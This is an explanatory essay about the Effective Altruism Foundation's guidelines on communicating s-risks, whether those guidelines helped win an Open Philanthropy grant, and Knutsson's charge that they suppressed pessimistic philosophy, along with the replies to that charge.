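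It is unclear what happened after 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* does not mention the guidelines or the promised reassessment. CLR did write there that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach, and that it left much of its research unpublished because making s-risks more salient could be harmful. Leaving research unpublished went further than the 2019 guidelines, which encouraged writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks. This suggests that CLR had its own reasons for caution by then.

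CLR was also short of money. It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, and it hoped to secure a grant from a large institutional funder, which it did not name. Neither CLR's review of 2023, which reports that Torges had left, nor its *2025 Plans* mentions the guidelines. As of December 2026, CLR is not known to have publicly announced that it had renewed the commitment again or ended it.

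### Did the guidelines buy the grant?

The funder, Open Philanthropy, clearly wanted a change in communication. It wrote that EAF's work needed careful communication and that it wanted to encourage a greater emphasis on shared objectives. It also endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, in which he tells authors who discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms to follow EAF's guidelines. This does not show that Open Philanthropy approved every recommendation in EAF's document, or that it wanted to silence pessimists rather than make them more careful.

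The guidelines probably helped EAF win the grant. EAF mentioned the grant when describing how the guidelines would increase funders' interest, and Vollmer and colleagues had already argued that following the guidelines would help suffering-focused altruists attract funding. What Knutsson gathered from the EAF manager also supports this. Open Philanthropy's stated worries make it plausible too, since a funder that is ambivalent about a charity because of its communication will naturally be keener once that communication improves.

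The evidence that the grant was formally conditional on the guidelines is much weaker. No public document contains such a condition, and Knutsson does not say that anyone told him of one. He reports that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines, but this does not imply a formal condition. If, for example, Open Philanthropy had a 30% chance of funding EAF without the guidelines and a 70% chance with them, a manager at EAF could truthfully say that the grant might not have happened otherwise, even if nobody had set a condition.

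An informal understanding is harder to rule out. Beckstead was negotiating communication guidelines with a charity whose grant he was investigating, so EAF's managers could easily have guessed what would please him. Such an understanding could influence what people wrote almost as strongly as a written condition, and it would leave much less evidence.

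## Knutsson's charge that the guidelines suppress ideas, and the replies

Most of Knutsson's objections do not depend on whether anyone paid EAF. He argued that the guidelines go against scientific ideals, because researchers should be free to pursue ideas and test them against competing ones. He also objected to the reading EAF recommended and to the way its managers approached writers. He did not believe that fear of violence was the whole reason for the arrangement.

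### Free inquiry

Knutsson worked at Stockholm University when Torges showed him the guidelines, which EAF wanted people to follow in scholarly publications too. Knutsson refused to endorse them for many reasons, one of which was that he thought a university employee should not endorse such guidelines at all. Torges compared this with the reservations of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so Knutsson was apparently not alone in seeing a difficulty for academics. But Torges gave no details, and the institute may have been uneasy about endorsing any such document, whatever it recommended.

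The difficulty is especially serious in philosophy. A biologist can often leave dangerous laboratory methods out of a paper and still publish the finding, but a philosopher who leaves out the conclusion that the future will probably be bad gives colleagues nothing to criticise. Sending the argument to a few researchers as a PDF only partly solves this, because the people most likely to find its flaws may never receive it.

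EAF's best defence is that researchers in other fields also consider the possible consequences of their work. In the passage on risky content, Vollmer and colleagues link to a paper by Bostrom on information hazards, which are harms that can result from spreading true information. They also acknowledge that some of the works they recommend might not suit an academic text, and trust authors to choose. An academic who took no money from EAF could ignore the guidelines without breaking any agreement.

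Knutsson (2025) returns to the question in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, which discusses John Leslie's 1996 list of "risks from philosophy". The list covers ideas that might make human extinction more likely, including negative utilitarianism and Schopenhauer's pessimism. Knutsson suggests that a similar list for s-risks might include the idea that adding more and more happy lives is important even at the cost of more extreme suffering, or that humanity has a cosmic purpose that involves settling the universe. But he writes that even if an idea is a risk factor, "it obviously does not follow that it should be silenced".

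That is true, but EAF did not rely on the risk alone. It also thought that little would be lost, since many articles already covered the theoretical questions. This is a reasonable consideration for a charity deciding what to publish, but much less convincing as advice to a philosopher with a new argument, because existing articles don't contain that argument.

Knutsson also believes that, some years before the guidelines, Gloor and MacAskill discussed whether effective altruists could adopt, as a compromise, a moral view on which suffering matters two or three times as much as happiness. He does not know whether they agreed on anything, but thinks nobody should make such agreements behind the scenes. People with different values can sensibly bargain over what to do, but it is stranger for them to bargain over what to believe. A middle position can also favour one side in practice. If the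 future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, giving suffering double weight still leaves a total of +800, in line with the optimist's conclusion, while someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight would put the total at −1,000.

### The recommended reading

EAF suggested seven works on questions of value and moral uncertainty. Five were by people whom the Future of Humanity Institute listed on its team page: Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill, Shulman, and Hilary Greaves with Ord. Knutsson pointed out that all of them except Greaves had written or endorsed the companion guidelines. A suffering-focused author who followed the suggestions would therefore promote the work of people on the other side of the deal.

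The list is less suspicious in context. EAF wanted its authors to mention views they disagreed with, and these philosophers were among the best-known defenders of such views in the community it hoped to cooperate with. The balance is different elsewhere in the document, where three of the nine works on cooperation were on the website of EAF's own research institute. Vollmer and colleagues also wrote only that authors "could consider" the works on value, which is a very weak recommendation.

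Knutsson was not certain that the July version had used stronger wording. If it had, authors would have felt more pressure, though they could still have chosen other works. The change would also suggest that EAF had listened to him. The question remains open because EAF refused to release the older text, though the answer may well be innocent.

Other suffering-focused authors have also complained about citations. In its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, the Center for Reducing Suffering says that Ord did not refer readers to academic defenders of the views he criticised, and lists many of them, including Clark Wolf, Jamie Mayerfeld and Joseph Mendola. Knutsson, who later listed the center as one of his affiliations, makes the same complaint about Ord's essay. Knutsson and EAF both want authors to tell readers about the best work on the other side. His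 grievance is stronger as a complaint about unequal treatment, because Beckstead recommended that his own side read suffering-focused work but did not ask them to present its best moral arguments.

### Three contacts with writers

EAF's managers also contacted people directly. Knutsson describes three cases, and in each he knows only part of what happened.

Knutsson once told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar called "Pessimism about the Future". In the abstract, the professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson does not name the professor or give a date, and he does not know what Torges wrote or said. He would not have minded if Torges had warned the professor to write carefully so that no extremist tried to kill people, but he feared that this or some later contact might be an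 attempt to silence someone. He reports no evidence that the professor changed or cancelled anything.

The second case concerns Knutsson's own work. On 26 July 2019, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had recently accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson said no, adding that the paper was already at the copy-editing stage and that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges let the matter drop. Someone else had also suggested a change after the paper was accepted, which Knutsson did not find especially problematic. Torges's suggestion bothered him because Torges had just made an agreement with Beckstead, who Knutsson thinks would have liked to see the paper edited or not published at all. Knutsson offers no evidence that Beckstead knew of the suggestion. Torges also had his own reason to make it, since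 EAF was asking everyone to avoid drawing attention to the option of destroying the world, and the paper's title draws attention to it.

The third case is from 6 September, when Richard Ngo asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments, in which someone kills everyone to make room for happier beings. He quoted Knutsson's paper. Vollmer then told Knutsson that he had spoken to the poster shortly beforehand, and that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Elsewhere in his essay, Knutsson describes this as a disposition to maybe silence online discussion of his argument. The discussion went ahead in this case, though it is fair to worry about what Vollmer might do in another. Vollmer's reported concern was with how the poster might present the argument, and he volunteered this to Knutsson himself.

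The cases show that EAF's managers were willing to raise their concerns with individual writers, including people they did not employ. A suggestion from the manager of a charity that also gives grants can carry more weight than the same suggestion from a colleague. But Knutsson does not report a threat, a promise of money or a demand in any of the three cases.

### The stated fear and other motives

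Knutsson presumes that the people behind the guidelines would justify them by citing the fear that pessimistic writing could lead an extremist to kill. He finds it hard to believe that this was their only motive. In his view, Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom have themselves done a lot to spread consequentialism and utilitarianism, and a standard objection to such theories is that they make killing right whenever it has the best results. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, accepts that a doctor ought to kill a healthy patient and give her organs to five people who would otherwise die, if there are no bad side effects.

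Knutsson adds that people who care enough about the far future may come to treat present violence and suffering as negligible. A young effective altruist who asked him for career advice wanted to bring about a "hedonic shockwave", which Knutsson took to mean filling the reachable universe with pleasure. He did not know whether the plan involved destroying the Earth. He also suggests that longtermist advocacy may already have led to killing, because people who are very concerned about the far future seem to him more likely to eat meat. He concludes that the guidelines' backers were probably worried specifically about killing that would prevent vast numbers of future beings from existing.

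He may be right about that, but they did not keep it secret. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that people with the NNT beliefs might impede altruists who want as positive a future as possible, and they put preventing harm according to other people's values first in their summary of the case for the guidelines. Most people would also fear an attempt at extinction more than other murders, whether or not they care about future generations, because it could kill everyone alive. A funder can fear such an attempt and also welcome seeing less of a philosophy it dislikes. The second motive does not make the attempt less dangerous, but it is a reason to check whether the funder has exaggerated the danger.

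Leslie had listed negative utilitarianism as a risk more than twenty years earlier, which is some evidence that the concern was not a pretext invented for the deal. Knutsson himself takes seriously the idea that moral views can lead to violence. For his own safety, he was most concerned about someone who thinks it extremely important to fill the future with positive value and believes he stands in the way. He also had the impression that some people in effective altruism and existential risk circles were unusually ready to think killing could be right. EAF worried instead about an extremist persuaded by arguments from Knutsson's side. If both fears are reasonable, they are a reason for everyone who writes about astronomical stakes to take some care, and it is fair to ask why EAF's authors should take so much more.

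### Shulman's reply

Shulman offered a partial answer in the discussion below Ngo's post. He wrote that he was not a utilitarian, though he was more sympathetic to consequentialism than most people, and that he rejected killing and replacing everyone. He argued that even utilitarians should want to modify their ideology and bind themselves not to do things that are terrible for the rest of society, because other people could then trust them and both sides would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. He also thought it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing people even one galaxy out of billions for the sake of a slightly greater total.

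In reply, Knutsson described a totalitarian leader who can dominate everyone else on Earth and so has little to gain from their trust. He asked whether a leader who had never committed to non-violence would find it optimal to do so at the moment when killing and replacing everyone becomes possible. He also doubted that humans can reliably bind themselves in this way.

Shulman answered that even such a dictator would have practical reasons for restraint. The dictator might be living in a computer simulation designed to show how they would treat other civilisations, or might one day meet aliens. The dictator's choice might also be evidence of what rulers with other ideologies do on distant planets. Shulman accepted that in a hypothetical case designed to exclude these complications, the dictator would commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason for everyone else to stop such people from gaining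 power. He added that where psychological commitment is hard, people can avoid seeking unaccountable power and help make their own conduct transparent. Knutsson thought it unwise to rely so heavily on speculation about simulations and other planets, because new discoveries might overturn it.

Another commenter pointed out that a pure utilitarian could not use all of Shulman's reply, because much of it relied on other moral views. Shulman agreed, and said this was why he had begun by saying he was not a utilitarian. His argument therefore defends people who promote utilitarianism better than it defends the theory, since someone can find utilitarianism attractive, promote work based on it and still have good reasons never to kill for it. That weakens Knutsson's inference that the guidelines' backers could not sincerely be so worried about violence.

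Suffering-focused altruists can use the same defence. They too gain from being trustworthy, and Knutsson had already given practical reasons why even a negative utilitarian might not want to cause extinction. Shulman thought the case for outside constraints was stronger against negative utilitarianism, because the theory gives no intrinsic value to anyone's life, even if the person living it values it. This could justify some extra caution about negative utilitarianism, but less about suffering-focused ethics as a whole. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that people often combine a special concern for suffering with other values that forbid destroying the world.

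The exchange is also evidence against any broad claim that effective altruists would not discuss Knutsson's argument. Shulman, who is on Beckstead's list of endorsers, publicly debated the argument with Knutsson less than two months after Torges shared the guidelines.

### How readers received the essay

Knutsson makes several other complaints about effective altruism in his essay, including that its reading lists are one-sided. Soon after he published it, someone else linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum in a thread called *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*. Most commenters were unimpressed. Peter Hurford, an effective altruist whom MacAskill had profiled in a book, thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to try to end the world. He criticised Knutsson for making essentially no attempt to verify his claims or give the people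 he accused a chance to reply.

Another commenter attributed many of the accusations to naivety, observed that organisations set ethical standards for how they conduct and share research, and objected that private correspondence should stay private. A third generally favoured criticising effective altruist organisations in public, but found the essay long-winded and thought a better-researched version at one-third the length could have been valuable. Someone else complained that the essay damaged the reputation of negative utilitarians as a whole. The essay's main defender in the thread, an anonymous academic, mostly argued about its other complaints and disputed Hurford's claim that it is standard practice to compile syllabi from work by one's own side.

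Hurford describes the guidelines more generously than their text supports. Few people would object to a request not to encourage attempts to end the world, but EAF also recommended leaving out how the future could be bad overall. Readers could not easily see the difference at the time because EAF had not yet published the guidelines.

Knutsson also heard from people outside the thread. Some found his points weak or thought he had behaved badly. Others said some of the behaviour he described was totally unacceptable, and one philosopher thought the behind-the-scenes activities sounded corrupt. He does not name these people, so their reactions show only that opinion was more divided than it appeared in the thread.

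One of his two main reasons for not seeking comment first was fear for his safety. He had received a threatening email when he worked in politics, and he writes that he once took extra precautions for a while because a philosopher posed a threat of lethal violence to him. He did not think anyone he named would kill him, but he worried that if word spread that he was asking questions, someone dangerous might hear of it and want to stop him before he published, which would no longer be possible once the essay was out. He also hoped that mentioning the risk might deter someone. Hurford did not believe that the essay put Knutsson's life at risk, and called this justification irresponsible and lazy.

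Knutsson's other reason was that he did not have time to investigate everything. He thought a lower standard of research was acceptable if the writer made clear which claims were impressions or suspicions. He accepted as fair the objection that such work should be done properly or not at all, but feared that he would then never have written the essay. He defended publishing private messages as a rare exception for possible corruption or other serious misconduct. He also apologised for an error, unrelated to the guidelines, in how he had first reported one of the messages.

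The complaint about a right of reply is only partly fair to Knutsson where the guidelines are concerned. In July he had already put his criticisms to all four of the guidelines' authors, but he speculated publicly about Beckstead's motives before writing to him. Knutsson also mentions that he had shared an early draft with some of the people he criticised, including EAF's authors, but this was in 2018, before the guidelines existed.

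### Later complaints and the effect on what people wrote

A commenter raised the complaint again on the forum in April 2021. The commenter, who had discussed the guidelines with Vollmer, argued that some influential organisations were biased against writing about how bad the far future could be. The commenter agreed that pessimists should not try to cause extinction, but thought they should be free to persuade people through civil discussion to give less priority to preventing it. The guidelines ruled out some ways of doing this, but the commenter found the arguments for them plausible and was not sure the guidelines were bad overall.

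The same commenter gave an example from 80,000 Hours, one of the organisations that endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. A page it featured discussed the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is neither good nor bad. The page called the reason for this asymmetry unclear and, according to the commenter, cited no work that argues for it. This suggests that the guidelines had not made every endorser's material balanced, although Beckstead had asked for less than that. Someone who had first called Knutsson's essay "very unconvincing and strange" decided after this exchange that the essay contained some reasonable evidence of bias, but still thought Knutsson had overstated it.

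The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, cited the essay in Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022) and quoted Knutsson's view that some people in these circles would say whatever achieved their goals. Torres also accused effective altruists more broadly of trying to silence critics. The main example was a critical paper by Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the political scientist Luke Kemp. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication and had worried that such criticism would cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Her account makes it more believable that worries about money could influence what people wrote. But it concerns criticism of leading figures rather than pessimism about the future, and Torres does not discuss the guidelines.

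Knutsson kept writing. The journal published his paper under its original title. In a working paper, Knutsson (2022) asked which acts affecting human extinction are morally permissible for someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He considered only moderate acts, such as setting priorities and accepting trade-offs, and argued that many are permissible.

His 2025 article relies on the ethics of risk, not negative utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad. It may be right to endanger pedestrians slightly by driving a little less cautiously to get an injured person to hospital in time to spare them chronic pain, but it would be wrong to do so just to make someone's pleasure more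 intense. Creating a new happy person may also be a pure benefit, if one ignores the effects on others. He therefore concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

In much of the article, Knutsson does the sort of work EAF had recommended, discussing practical options such as preventing conflicts and moral improvement. But he also doubts that positive value exists, and he introduces s-risks by asking readers to imagine a world of relentless torment. About a week after the article appeared, a forum user recommended it for a debate week on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or other ways of affecting the future. By then, at least, effective altruists could discuss the subject openly on their forum.

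Knutsson's own case, however, is a poor test of whether the guidelines discouraged people, because he had rejected them, left EAF's research institute and gone public. The people most likely to hold back were those who wanted EAF's money or goodwill, and they had the least reason to say publicly that they had done so. Readers would have no way of knowing about essays that were dropped before being written. EAF did intend to promote future pessimism less, so some reduction in its own output would be unsurprising. But neither Knutsson nor the 2021 commenter names a text that an author abandoned or rewrote because of the guidelines.
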